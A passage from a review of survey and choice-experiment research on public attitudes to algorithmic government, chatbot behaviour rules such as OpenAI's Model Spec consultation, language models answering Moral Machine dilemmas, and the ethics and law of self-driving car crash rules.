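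König and colleagues found hardly any difference between their policing and skin cancer scenarios, perhaps because neither asked respondents to imagine a punishment. The policing algorithm directed patrols and the medical one led to more screening, so respondents probably thought of themselves as people whom the algorithm would protect. A survey could give a different result if it asked them to imagine living in an area that the police searched because of a false prediction.

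Opinion on algorithmic government in general is divided. Magistro's study covers 17,000 people in 16 member countries of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. A narrow majority, 55.6 percent, supported more than half of the reasons for using algorithms in the survey, and this was fairly consistent across countries. Conjoint experiments can miss this division. Horvath and colleagues' respondents had to pick one of two systems that both used AI, so their choices show which system people prefer, but not whether they would accept either.

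There is little evidence that the people subject to a decision want something different from other people, partly because few studies survey them. The British visa survey asked UK residents about a procedure for people who want to move there, so it left out most of those the procedure would affect. Respondents asked about parking permits, which were more likely to affect them, were more sensitive to a cost of £100. But the visa question said the government would bear the cost, so the difference might only show that people mind a cost more when they pay it themselves.

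Health surveys reach more of the people affected. In a Danish survey, 36.5 percent of respondents had a chronic illness and 14.2 percent had stayed in hospital in the past year. Both groups had much the same priorities as other respondents. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* found that 62 percent of more than 12,000 patients viewed facilities that use AI to assist in diagnosis positively. The share was 79.7 percent among patients who called themselves AI experts and 46.2 percent among those with no knowledge of AI. This gap is larger than any the Danish survey found between patients and other people, although the two surveys asked different questions.

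König and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who have suffered discrimination by human decision-makers are more accepting of algorithms, which they presume to be fairer. The researchers also expect people harmed by an algorithm to care more about transparency than the respondents in their study did.

### From a table to a refusal

Most people know little about the systems these surveys describe. In a survey of the Pittsburgh area by Pitt Cyber (2023), a policy institute at the University of Pittsburgh, only 8 percent of residents had heard of a public algorithm their local governments used, although the city and county had used several. Horvath and colleagues point out that, outside an experiment, citizens rarely get a table of a system's features and may not look for one. They suggest testing how different official descriptions of a system affect people's views.

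The table shown to respondents may also contain facts that a government does not have. In 2020, Britain cancelled school exams because of the pandemic and used an algorithm to predict pupils' grades, but dropped it after widespread criticism. A survey could have asked beforehand whether people would accept a system that was 90 percent accurate, but nobody could have measured the real algorithm's accuracy, because the pupils had not sat the exams.

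An overall accuracy rate also doesn't show who is harmed by the errors. In the Netherlands, a biased algorithm for detecting benefit fraud wrongly accused thousands of families, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. A hypothetical system that checks 500,000 families and is right 99 percent of the time makes 5,000 mistakes. Many survey respondents would find 99 percent accuracy reassuring, but they might not if they read that most of the 5,000 families were innocent, belonged to the same minority and had to repay money they needed.

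The American field experiment is unusual in comparing people's opinions with their behaviour. It recruited workers for what looked like ordinary paid tasks and asked their views on government algorithms. Three days later, the workers learned whether they had got a $3 job or a $1 job. Some read that an algorithm had decided, and others that a member of staff had. In fact, the researchers assigned the jobs at random, and all the workers did the same task. Several days later, about 1,500 people also completed a final survey that appeared to come from a different employer.

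Workers with an algorithmic boss were less satisfied with their assignment and put less effort into the task. Yet their views on algorithms in public policy did not change, even when the algorithm had given them the worse job. People may not connect a decision about their own pay with decisions about parole or food stamps. Or disappointment over two dollars may be too small to change their political views, even if it affects how hard they work. Either way, an algorithm's decision can change how people behave without changing their opinion of government algorithms, so acceptance in a survey does not reliably predict cooperation.

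Information had more influence than experience. Workers rated expert comments, with some reading mostly favourable comments about AI and others reading about fashion. Several days later, those who had read the favourable comments were somewhat more supportive of using algorithms in public policy. A few sentences about a system's merits in a conjoint experiment can therefore shift the opinions that the experiment is meant to measure.

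Governments could learn more by studying people who have just received a decision. An agency that already uses an algorithm could randomly vary whether refused applicants get an explanation, a hearing or a human review, and then record how many appeal, complain or apply again. Running a conjoint experiment with similar applicants beforehand would show whether the features people choose in a survey also make a real refusal easier to accept.

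## What has the public been asked about chatbots, and do language models choose as people do?

Researchers use choice experiments in two ways with language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some ask people how a chatbot should respond to difficult requests. Others give the models the Moral Machine's dilemmas and compare the models' answers with those people gave earlier. Only the first approach provides new evidence about what the public wants.

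### Deleting a post and refusing a request

The most similar earlier experiment was about social media. In *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation* (2023), Kozyreva and colleagues showed 2,564 Americans posts that denied an election result, the Holocaust or climate change, or that opposed vaccination, and asked them whether to remove each post and whether to penalise the account. In this conjoint experiment, the researchers randomly varied features such as the account holder's party, the number of followers, the harm done and whether it was a repeat offence.

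Majorities preferred removing harmful falsehoods to protecting free speech, but people were more reluctant to suspend an account than to delete a post. They were more likely to choose either measure when the harm was severe or the offence was repeated, while the account holder's party and number of followers hardly mattered. Republicans were less willing than Democrats or independents to delete posts or suspend accounts on all four topics.

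Studies of chatbots more often have people rate or rank complete responses. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) found that people reacted worst to a direct refusal and least badly when the chatbot partly complied. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), 478 people rated how confident a chatbot seemed. Their ratings differed greatly between genuine answers, invented answers and refusals, but not detectably between groups that saw different patterns of refusal. *CompanionSim* (2026) found that people in an American sample liked and trusted a companion-like chatbot less when it pointed out that it was an AI.

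These ratings measure how people react to a response, which may differ from the rule they would choose. Someone can dislike being refused and still want chatbots to refuse other people's dangerous requests, much as people approve of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save others but would rather not ride in one. A user might also find reminders that a chatbot is a machine annoying but support a rule that requires them.

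### Ranking answers for OpenAI

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a document called the Model Spec that sets out how its models should behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) compared this document with the preferences of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

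Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, or messages that a user might send to a chatbot, on subjects where people can reasonably disagree. They ranked four responses to each prompt, explained their ranking and rated criteria for a good answer, but did not read the Model Spec itself. The researchers generated three of the responses to represent different opinions about the best answer, and the fourth came from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

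The researchers then gave the Model Spec to another model, GPT-5 Thinking, and had it rank the same responses. On average, people agreed with its rankings about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on fairness, objectivity and expressing uncertainty. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

It is unclear how much of this agreement was due to the Model Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that it had already trained the ranking model on data related to human preferences, so the model might have agreed with participants nearly as often without the document. Having the same model rank the responses with and without the Model Spec would show how much the document changed the agreement.

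OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a model looked for patterns, suggested new wording and kept the suggestions that brought the rankings closer to participants' own. In the other, a researcher read the answers and wrote proposals, and a model judged whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher inferred, for example, that people would want a chatbot to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, a point the automated method had missed. OpenAI did not ask participants whether they agreed with the final proposals.

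OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which proposals to adopt. *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI, reports that one change clarified that the models may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic or candidate, as long as it does not exploit people's particular characteristics to manipulate them. Many participants also wanted to allow more political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI rejected this because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. A large share supported allowing erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI said this matched its existing intentions but postponed it until it had better safeguards.

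OpenAI had a good reason to hesitate about political content, because a participant who compares four answers to one user cannot see the effect of millions of tailored messages. The decision also shows how little power participants had. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI presents such surveys as a way to help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves, but LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) points out that the final decision remained with the company.

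### Reasons, rankings and written principles

Rankings of whole responses do not show which features of a response mattered. Two answers to a question about universal basic income, for example, may differ in length, tone, evidence and conclusion. Conjoint experiments were designed to solve this problem.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) tried to recover the reasons from the criteria that OpenAI's participants had rated. For each prompt, participants rated six criteria from −10 (the chatbot should avoid this) to 10 (it should do this) and could add their own. Removing unclear or irrelevant entries left 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria. The researchers also produced a short version with up to four popular and compatible criteria per prompt.

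One prompt came from a manager who thinks women are too emotional for leadership and asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. On average, the participants who rated the relevant criteria wanted the chatbot to state a clear moral objection and to keep a neutral, non-judgmental tone. Under the short version, the chatbot should warn about the legal risks, challenge the stereotype, mention the business advantages of women in leadership and not encourage men-only advertising. The short version omits both the moral objection and the neutral tone, so it doesn't specify how far the chatbot should criticise the manager.

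To test the criteria, the researchers had 982 people rank new responses to 140 of the prompts. The response that met more of the important criteria was the one an individual preferred in a little over 60 percent of pairs. It was the one the crowd ranked higher in about 75 percent. The two figures differ because people disagree with one another. If every pair split people 70 to 30, a score that matched the crowd three quarters of the time would match an individual in

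0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 60 percent

of cases. A low success rate with individuals is therefore compatible with criteria that describe the crowd fairly well.

Another approach is to have people vote on written principles. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did this in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, about 1,000 Americans voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own. The researchers turned the results into a list of principles and trained a model to follow them. In their tests, the model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own principles and did about as well in language and mathematics.

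A vote on principles shows which rules people endorse, including rules that no current chatbot follows. But people can endorse two rules without saying which should prevail when they conflict. Someone might agree that a chatbot should respect its users and that it should oppose discrimination, without having decided what it should tell the manager. Ranking responses makes people face that conflict, but the researcher then has to infer the rule behind their choices, and they might reject that rule if they saw it in writing.

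People can also rank only the responses they receive. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* found that responses generated in the usual way were too similar to reveal the main differences in values around the world. The researchers therefore prompted models to produce deliberately different responses and collected 233,319 comparisons in five countries. OpenAI also generated responses to represent different opinions, but it relied on a model to predict what those opinions were. A view the model left out could appear only in participants' own comments.

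The two methods would work better together. Researchers could ask people to vote on principles, show them responses that follow each principle, and then ask whether they still support the ones they chose. They could also borrow Kozyreva and colleagues' design and randomly vary a refusal's tone, its explanation and the harm the request might cause.

### Language models as Moral Machine players

*The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2023), an early test of the second kind, put the vehicle dilemmas to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and a version of Meta's Llama 2. Takemoto generated 50,000 dilemmas with the original rules, though GPT-4 answered only 10,000 of them because of the cost. Each prompt described in words who would die and who would survive if the car stayed on course or swerved, and the model had to say whether "Case 1" or "Case 2" was better.

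GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made a clear choice in about 95 percent of cases, PaLM 2 in nearly all and Llama 2 in about 80 percent. A larger version of Llama 2 almost never chose, so Takemoto left it out. A refusal to rank lives did not count as an answer, as in the human experiment.

Most of the models favoured humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, as people do. PaLM 2 slightly favoured smaller groups. When Takemoto asked PaLM 2 for its reasons, it often replied that its choice would cause fewer deaths, even when it had saved the smaller group, so its result looks more like a mistake in reading the dilemma than a preference for more deaths.

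bin Ahmad and Takemoto later extended the test to 52 models available by the end of 2024. The table shows the approximate AMCEs they report for people, for the GPT-4 family and for most of the later GPT-4o family.

| Preference | People | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | Above 0.9 | 0.9 |
| More lives over fewer | 0.6 | Above 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Lawful over unlawful | 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
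| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 0.5 | Above 0.5 |
| Women over men | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Fit over less fit | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

An effect of 0.9 means GPT-4 spared the humans in about 95 percent of the dilemmas that set them against pets, compared with about 80 percent for people. Takemoto suggests models make more uncompromising decisions, but the human figure averages over millions of people who disagree, while a model is more like one person answering thousands of questions. A single player who always saved humans would have an effect of 1. Researchers would have to compare models with individual players to find out whether models are unusually rigid.

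The format may also explain a little of the difference, since players who read descriptions, as the models did, showed larger effects than other players.

### How close is close?

Both studies summarise a model's agreement with people as a single distance. They take the difference between the model's AMCE and the human one for each of the nine attributes, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. A distance of zero would mean that all nine of the model's effects match the human ones exactly.

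The number is easier to interpret with a baseline. A model that tossed a coin would have an effect of zero on every attribute. If we take the human effects as roughly 0.6 for species and for number, 0.5 for age, 0.35 for lawfulness, 0.3 for status, 0.2 for fitness, 0.1 for sex and for pedestrians, and 0.06 for inaction, the coin's distance is

√(0.6² + 0.6² + 0.5² + 0.35² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.06²) ≈ 1.1

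The GPT-4 models, at a distance of 0.6 to 0.8, and the large Llama models, at 0.7 to 0.8, are clearly closer to people than a coin toss is. The GPT-4o family, at 0.9 to 1.0, is only slightly closer. Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus, at 1.2, are further from people than a coin toss. They share people's preference for humans over pets, but they exaggerate some human preferences and reverse others, such as those for fit and high-status people. Two small models from Google's Gemma 2 family are at about 2.0.

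Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, compared 75 model configurations, 95 percent of them released in 2024 or 2025. Larger models were closer to the human averages, but the distance fell by only about 21 percent with each tenfold increase in size, so halving it would take a model about a thousand times larger. The paper's simplest fitted equation gives a distance of about 1.1, the same as the coin's, for a model with ten billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and about 0.7 for a model with a trillion.

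Models that reason at length before answering were also closer to people, and the difference was larger among small models. In the fitted equation, reasoning reduces the distance by about 30 percent for a model with one billion parameters and 9 percent for one with a hundred billion. After accounting for size and reasoning, newer models were no closer than older ones, but the release dates cover too short a period to rule out a trend. The sizes of the commercial models are estimates because their makers do not publish them.

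A smaller distance is not necessarily better. The human averages come from forced choices by a self-selected group of players, so a model can move closer to them while moving away from what people say they want. Suppose a model matched the averages on six attributes but ignored sex, status and fitness, as most of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted cars to do. Its distance would be about 0.37, and it could reduce this only by favouring women, executives and athletes. Takemoto acknowledges that he measures agreement with these preferences, which come mostly from Western countries, not with a universal moral standard.

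### Updates, prompts and languages

A model's answers can change sharply after an update. The March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 strongly favoured people who crossed legally, with an effect of 0.7, but later versions were almost neutral. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash went from an effect of 0.7 in favour of passengers to 0.7 in favour of pedestrians, while the average preferences of countries on that attribute differ by only about 0.2. Updates did not consistently bring models closer to people. The eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 was twice as far from the human averages as its predecessor of the same size.

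Small changes to the prompt also matter. In *Robustness of Large Language Models in Moral Judgements* (2025), Oh and Demberg found that replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' answers. They argue that the way earlier studies presented the options distorted the results, and that those studies' conclusions about models' moral judgments do not hold. This criticism applies to Takemoto's method, which gives every model the same prompt. A thorough test would vary the wording as well as the dilemma. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) partly did this by putting 27 trolley dilemmas to 14 models under ten ethical framings, a total of 3,780 combinations.

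*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024) tested 19 models in more than 100 languages. Most did not agree strongly with human preferences, but they agreed about as well in languages with little training data as in widely used ones. Other research that bin Ahmad and Takemoto cite found that models' moral biases vary between languages. Both findings can be true because a model can differ from people by the same amount in two languages but in different ways. For example, it might give more weight than people do to obeying the law in one language and to sparing women in the other.

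Even consistent answers would be weak evidence of how a model would drive, because the prompt supplies facts that a car would have to detect. According to bin Ahmad and Takemoto, the large models, which agree best with people, are also too slow for decisions that a car must make in milliseconds. A model's answer to a written dilemma is a stated preference at most, and a working system might act differently.

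### Models as stand-ins for respondents

If models agreed closely enough with people, researchers could survey the models instead, which would be faster and cheaper. Argyle and colleagues proposed this in *Out of One, Many* (2023). They gave GPT-3 descriptions of real participants in American surveys, such as their age, race and politics, and had it answer as those people. Its answers reproduced many of the patterns in the human data.

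Later tests were less encouraging. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT play respondents to a large American election survey and rate various social groups. The average ratings were close to the real ones, but the simulated respondents varied too little, and the relationships between their characteristics and their opinions were often wrong. Minor changes to the prompt's wording altered the results, and the same prompt gave different results three months later.

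Choice experiments depend on this variation. A simulated sample in which 95 percent of respondents make the same choice would hide a real minority of one in five. Simulated answers can also differ between groups where real people's answers don't. In *Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025), Kim, Kwon and colleagues had models answer the dilemmas as people with different backgrounds. The models' answers varied more with background than real people's do, and the assigned politics had the strongest influence. Among the Moral Machine's human players, politics and other personal characteristics made little difference.

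Simulated respondents may still help researchers find confusing questions before they pay for a human sample. They are least reliable for new questions about machines, because there are no human answers to check them against. OpenAI relied on models in a similar way in its survey, using them to judge whether participants' comments supported a proposed rule. The company had already recruited about 1,000 participants and could have asked some of them directly.

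## Should the public's choices decide how a machine is built?

A designer who knows what the public prefers still has to decide whether to act on it. The philosopher John Harris called the Moral Machine experiment "useless", and he finds it outrageous that people's preferences might settle who lives and who dies. Three of the researchers who ran the experiment helped design a voting system that turns its players' answers into a rule for cars. Other philosophers and lawyers want the data to have some influence on the design but not determine it.

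### The case for consulting the public

The argument rests on four premises, which do not all support the same conclusion.

The easiest claim to defend is that somebody has to set the rules in advance. bidt, a Bavarian research institute, points out that a human driver's decisions affect only the people nearby, while a manufacturer's apply to every car that runs its software. Manufacturers also cannot avoid the decision by leaving the matter alone. *What Should AI See?* (Chan, Dardashti and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from the software that interprets a car's camera images. For each part of an image, the software estimates how likely it is to show a road, a person or something else, and by default it picks the likeliest category. This default treats overlooking a pedestrian as no worse than mistaking an empty road for a pedestrian, so engineers who keep it have made a moral judgment,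 even if they never noticed it.

Another premise is that experts disagree. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, observe that most moral theories give people equal standing but differ on what follows from it. In the Switch dilemma, utilitarians would divert the trolley, killing one person to save five. Some philosophers who believe in strict duties would refuse, and a strict egalitarian should presumably toss a coin, which gives all six people the same chance. A government that left the matter to ethicists could pick the ones who already agreed with it. Moral theories also depend partly on philosophers' own intuitions, which the wording of a case can sway. These are good reasons not to let ethicists make the final decision, but they do not show that the public would judge better, and the public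 is divided too.

The argument also assumes that people will reject machines whose rules offend them. In Bonnefon and colleagues' surveys, people were much less willing to buy a car if regulation required it to minimise deaths. This finding concerns what a rule would achieve, not whether it is right. Savulescu and colleagues reply that governments could use incentives or even compulsion to get people into more ethical cars. But a democratic government can do that only if voters let it, so public opinion would still limit its options.

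Finally, people who are exposed to a risk deserve a say in it. Savulescu and colleagues accept that a law can be legitimate without majority support if the public took part in making it, for example by electing the legislators. They think that when a government is still choosing a policy, public preference for an option counts in its favour, though other reasons can outweigh it. The premise therefore supports public participation, which can take forms other than surveys.

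Chan and colleagues describe an argument by Millar that passengers should choose for themselves. Millar compares cars to medicine: doctors need a patient's consent for end-of-life decisions, so engineers should not decide for a passenger whether the car hits a child or a tunnel wall. But the child has not consented to the passenger's choice. Savulescu and colleagues also warn that free choice would bring back the social dilemma of autonomous vehicles.

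### Three uses for the answers

A designer or government that accepts some of these premises can use survey results in different ways.

| Use | What happens to a result | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Binding input | The designer builds the rule from people's choices | Noothigattu and colleagues' voting system |
| One consideration among others | The designer weighs people's choices against moral principles, law and technical limits, and may reject them | Collective reflective equilibrium, described below |
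| Warning of a backlash | The designer sets the rule on other grounds but learns where to expect resistance | Awad and colleagues' advice to policymakers |

Awad and colleagues mostly treat the public's preferences as a warning. In *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024) point to two passages where Awad and colleagues assume that ethicists' recommendations would be useless if they differed too much from citizens' views, and where they want policymakers to be "if not responsive, at least cognizant" of national differences. Awad and colleagues go somewhat further when they call the three strongest preferences building blocks for a universal machine ethics, although they add that policymakers may not endorse these preferences in the end.

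Savulescu and colleagues object that the strength of a preference is a poor criterion for choosing the building blocks. In the Eastern cluster of countries, the preference for the young was weaker than the preference for the lawful. In the Southern cluster, the preference for high-status people was nearly as strong as the one for the young. A government that adopted its own region's strongest preferences could end up with quite different rules, some of which would be hard to defend.

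The premise about rejection supports using the data only as a warning. The other three premises can support giving the data some weight, but none makes a survey result binding. That would require a further premise, such as that a rule is right because most people prefer it.

### From what people prefer to what is right

Kim and colleagues, who also criticised the use of ethicists' intuitions as data, reject that further premise. They call it a "naturalistic fallacy" to infer what ought to be done from facts alone. "Most people would spare the young, so cars ought to spare the young" is not a valid argument, because its conclusion contains an "ought" and its premise does not. Adding the premise that machines ought to reflect people's observed preferences would make it valid, but that premise is implausible as a general principle, since most people cheat a little and whole societies have approved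 of slavery.

Kim and colleagues apply the objection to the Moral Machine. If players in some country valued the lives of an ethnic minority less, a car programmed from their answers would protect that minority less. The Moral Machine researchers avoided this by leaving ethnicity out of the dilemmas, but that was itself a moral decision. Kim and colleagues think the result is an inaccurate picture of a culture, because it omits a widespread bias, and an unsound basis for ethics, because nobody has evaluated the remaining preferences. The models fitted to the answers contain "utilities", but that does not make them a sounder basis for ethics. These utilities only record what people picked, perhaps out of prejudice, whereas a utilitarian wants to maximise something valuable in itself, such as happiness.

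Survey data still have a place in their account. How an ethical principle applies usually depends on facts, some of which concern what people believe or want. Suppose a designer accepts, on grounds other than survey data, that a car should not frighten pedestrians without good reason. Only pedestrians can tell the designer how close a passing car has to be to frighten them. Their answers then help set the rule for passing distance, but they don't have to justify the principle behind it.

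Savulescu and colleagues give survey data a larger role. They assume, as many moral philosophers do, that an intuition about a case can be evidence for a moral view. The intuition stops counting as evidence if it turns out to come from prejudice, and counts for more if people in many cultures share it. On this account, a survey can give us a reason to believe that a rule is right, though it does not make the rule right.

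The Moral Machine itself shows that agreement across cultures is not enough to justify building a preference into a machine. Players in all the countries compared tended to spare executives over homeless people, but most chose to treat the two equally when given sliders that allowed it. Every culture can share the same bias, so people also have to still hold the preference after reflecting on it.

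### Can a dilemma test whether a machine is ethical?

Engineers often measure progress with a benchmark, which is a set of test cases with a way of scoring the answers. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, argues that moral dilemmas cannot serve as benchmarks. An image benchmark works because a photograph of a dog has a correct label, but philosophers design moral dilemmas to have no agreed answer. A test that compares a machine's choices with the Moral Machine's averages measures how closely the machine agrees with a group of people, not how ethical it is.

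In LaCroix's view, philosophers use dilemmas to find out what our judgments depend on. People judge the Switch and Footbridge dilemmas differently, although one person's death saves five in both, so we look for a difference that could explain why. The resulting explanation has the form "if your intuitions are like this, then here is why", and it doesn't show which act is right.

This also describes what a conjoint experiment can do. Paulo and colleagues mention a similar defence of unrealistic thought experiments, which holds that stable contrasts between similar cases are informative even if the cases are far-fetched. They think it could apply to the Moral Machine, perhaps after small changes to the design. LaCroix's objection therefore counts only against using the experiment's results as an answer key, and the experiment can still serve as research on moral psychology.

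Some people who think there are no objective moral facts reply that matching public opinion may be as close to ethical behaviour as a machine can get. LaCroix accepts that the data suit this purpose, but wants developers to say that they are measuring social acceptability. Otherwise, a carmaker could advertise a car as ethical because it agrees with the average Moral Machine player. Scores that compare language models with these players could also be mistaken for measures of ethics.

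The objection is weaker for easy cases. Hardly any moral theory would let a car kill a person to save a cat, so a test of such cases could catch gross failures without ranking the systems that pass. Even in these cases, the answers counted as correct reflect their time, and Savulescu and colleagues suggest that later generations may regard our preference for humans over animals as a prejudice.

### Prejudice and rights

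Smaller studies with trolley dilemmas have found that many people favour compatriots over foreigners, and that some discriminate by race, class or disability. Savulescu and colleagues conclude that certain preferences should carry no weight, however strong they are. Nearly everyone once held views about women or heretics that we now consider prejudiced, and people made moral progress partly by arguing against common intuitions. A binding survey would have blocked that progress. Averaging the answers could also leave a minority with little influence, even when everyone's answers count equally.

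Defenders of public preferences can reply that this calls for filtering the data, not discarding all of it. Constitutions work this way, since voters choose a government but cannot vote away certain rights. The filter has to come from outside the survey, so accepting it means giving up the idea that the public's choices are binding. It also has to be explicit, because if researchers simply omit race from the attributes, as most have done, nobody can tell which other features they considered and rejected.

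### What dilemmas teach the public about cars

Asking people about crashes may change how they see the technology. In *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, Tolmeijer, Arpatzoglou and colleagues (2023) argue that the focus on dilemmas leads people to believe that choosing victims is the main problem for self-driving cars. They cite research in which potential buyers named ethical dilemmas as the most important issue to solve.

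Their own experiment shows how easily opinions about the cars change. They had 406 people read six descriptions, all based on real information, and rate how likely they would be to use each car. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average was about 0.56 for neutral descriptions of what a car could do, 0.43 for descriptions that mentioned crashes, and 0.69 for descriptions that included benefits and compared crashes with those of human drivers. Everybody read the descriptions in this order, so the last figure may also reflect what they had learned from the earlier ones. The experiment varied information about safety, not exposure to dilemmas, so it supports the worry only indirectly. It also makes surveys less useful as a warning, because a backlash in one survey might disappear if the next one included different facts.

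Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, worries that people who read about a car that recognises executives may think the technology is far more capable than it is. Hölzer points out that current systems cannot reliably detect age, sex or social status and sometimes miscount people. Drivers who overestimate a car's abilities may pay too little attention to the road.

Researchers could reduce both problems by telling participants what cars can detect and how rare such crashes are. They could also easily test whether answering dilemmas changes people's trust in the cars. One group could answer dilemmas and another could answer questions about ordinary driving, and both could then say how safe they think the cars are.

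### Looking for a balance

Savulescu and colleagues propose a method called collective reflective equilibrium in practice. It builds on the philosopher John Rawls's account of how one person can reach a consistent moral view. The person compares general principles with judgments about particular cases and revises one or the other until they fit together. In the collective version, the judgments come from the public and the aim is a policy.

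The method needs data on public attitudes, checked for prejudice and misleading questions, and a set of moral theories that philosophers still take seriously after decades of criticism. Its users look for a policy that fits both. Public attitudes count for little where ethicists largely agree, as they do on racial discrimination, and for much more where reasonable people disagree.

This explains why a government could listen to the public about saving more lives but ignore it about race. But the method has no rule for resolving conflicts between a theory and a popular intuition. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, which discusses using the method to allocate organs and ventilators, concedes that it is unclear which should take priority. Two committees could therefore follow the method faithfully and write different rules.

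Paulo and Kirchmair (2025), in *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, want to reduce this uncertainty by appealing to human rights. According to Hölzer's review, they think a policy has more support the better it reflects public preferences and fits moral theories, and they use human rights to decide when the result is unclear. Their book includes a dialogue between a professor who distrusts surveys and one who defends them.

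In their example, the survey results conflict on whether people want cars to ignore age. The ethical theories conflict too, because Kantian ethics forbids distinctions by personal features, while a utilitarian may favour the young, who have more life ahead of them. Most legal systems prohibit age discrimination, so under the tie-breaker the car should ignore age.

Hölzer supports the proposal but doubts that human rights add an independent reason. Discrimination may already be wrong under moral theories on the same grounds, in which case the tie-breaker counts the same argument twice. He also notes that human rights can rule out a policy without showing which of the remaining policies is best. For example, if staying on course and choosing at random both respect everyone's rights, the method gives no reason to prefer either.

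Hölzer also disputes a figure behind what Paulo and Kirchmair call perhaps their most important finding, that most people want to protect the larger group. They report that in Bigman and Gray's second study, 81.6 percent wanted to save more lives and 17.9 percent preferred equal treatment. Hölzer reads the supplementary data as showing that 81.6 percent preferred equal treatment. The other results make his reading unlikely. In the first study, 39.7 percent chose equal treatment on this question, and the second study's wording made that answer less popular on half of the questions. A fall to 17.9 percent fits this pattern much better than a rise to 81.6 percent.

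Another approach is to have people deliberate before they choose. Rawls wanted those who settle moral conflicts to know the relevant facts, reason logically and imagine the position of everyone affected. An online player who answers 13 dilemmas in a few minutes may do none of this. Deliberation makes the results more credible as considered judgments, but less useful for predicting how the wider public, which has not deliberated, will react. A government that wants to use the data for both purposes therefore needs to collect choices with and without deliberation.

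### What governments decided

Germany's transport minister appointed an ethics commission in 2016, and it published 20 rules for self-driving cars in June 2017, more than a year before the Moral Machine's results appeared. Chan and colleagues discuss several of them. Rule 7 requires cars to accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people, as far as the technology allows. Rule 9 forbids offsetting victims against one another, but under the same rule, programming a car to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".

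These parts of rule 9 seem to conflict, since a car that saves five people instead of one has apparently offset the one against the five. The commission answers that when engineers write the program, nobody knows who the victims will be. Someone who is equally likely to be any of the six people has a five in six chance of belonging to the larger group, so the program lowers everybody's risk in advance. The argument is weaker if some people are usually alone, as cyclists often are, because they would benefit less than families who travel together.

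The rules match the strongest preference in the Moral Machine survey, which was for sparing humans over pets. They also allow saving more lives over fewer, but prohibit favoring the young. A government that had treated the survey as binding would have had to accept all three preferences.

Germany then passed a law on autonomous driving in 2021. In the unofficial translation that Hölzer uses, it requires an accident-avoidance system that aims to avoid and reduce harm. If the system cannot avoid harming one legal interest or another, it must give human life the highest priority. If every option endangers human life, it must not weigh people further by their personal characteristics. A German carmaker therefore could not lawfully build a car that favours women or executives, even if a survey found that the public wanted one.

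The law settles less about other dilemmas. In *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, Kirchmair (2023) writes of their "(non-)regulation", although he considers Germany the first country to regulate self-driving cars in this way. He also reports that the European Union followed with an implementing regulation in August 2022.

In 2020, an expert group for the European Commission recommended distributing risk fairly in everyday driving and expected acceptable behaviour in dilemmas to follow from that, according to Chan and colleagues. The group did not turn survey answers into crash rules, although its members included Bonnefon, who co-wrote the Moral Machine paper. Under its recommendations, cars may behave differently around cyclists, wheelchair users or people with impaired vision to make up for the greater danger these people face today. The group also said that engineers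 cannot apply its principles mechanically and should discuss them with the wider public.

Extra care is compatible with the German ban as long as it applies to ordinary driving and the ban applies to unavoidable deaths. In practice, the two situations may be hard to separate. A car that always keeps more distance from wheelchair users will also be more likely to hit someone else when a crash becomes unavoidable. Ignoring personal features does not guarantee equal protection either. Sensors detect small people less easily, so a car may brake later for a child.

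International technical rules leave even less room for public preferences. Hölzer describes a United Nations regulation for cars that can keep their lane automatically but may ask the driver to take over. Such a car may swerve to avoid a collision only if three conditions hold:

- Swerving is at least as safe as braking, both for the people in the car and for other road users.
- It does not cause a collision with anyone in the car's new path.
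- It does not force a vehicle in the other lane to brake so hard that its driver loses control of the situation.

A car that swerves into one bystander to save five people breaks the condition about collisions, even though most survey participants would approve. Hölzer thinks braking should be the default for more highly automated cars too, at least until they can reliably estimate the risks of swerving. Participants in the study by Meder and colleagues might agree, since they preferred a car to stay in its lane when they did not know the odds.

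### An experiment with Volkswagen

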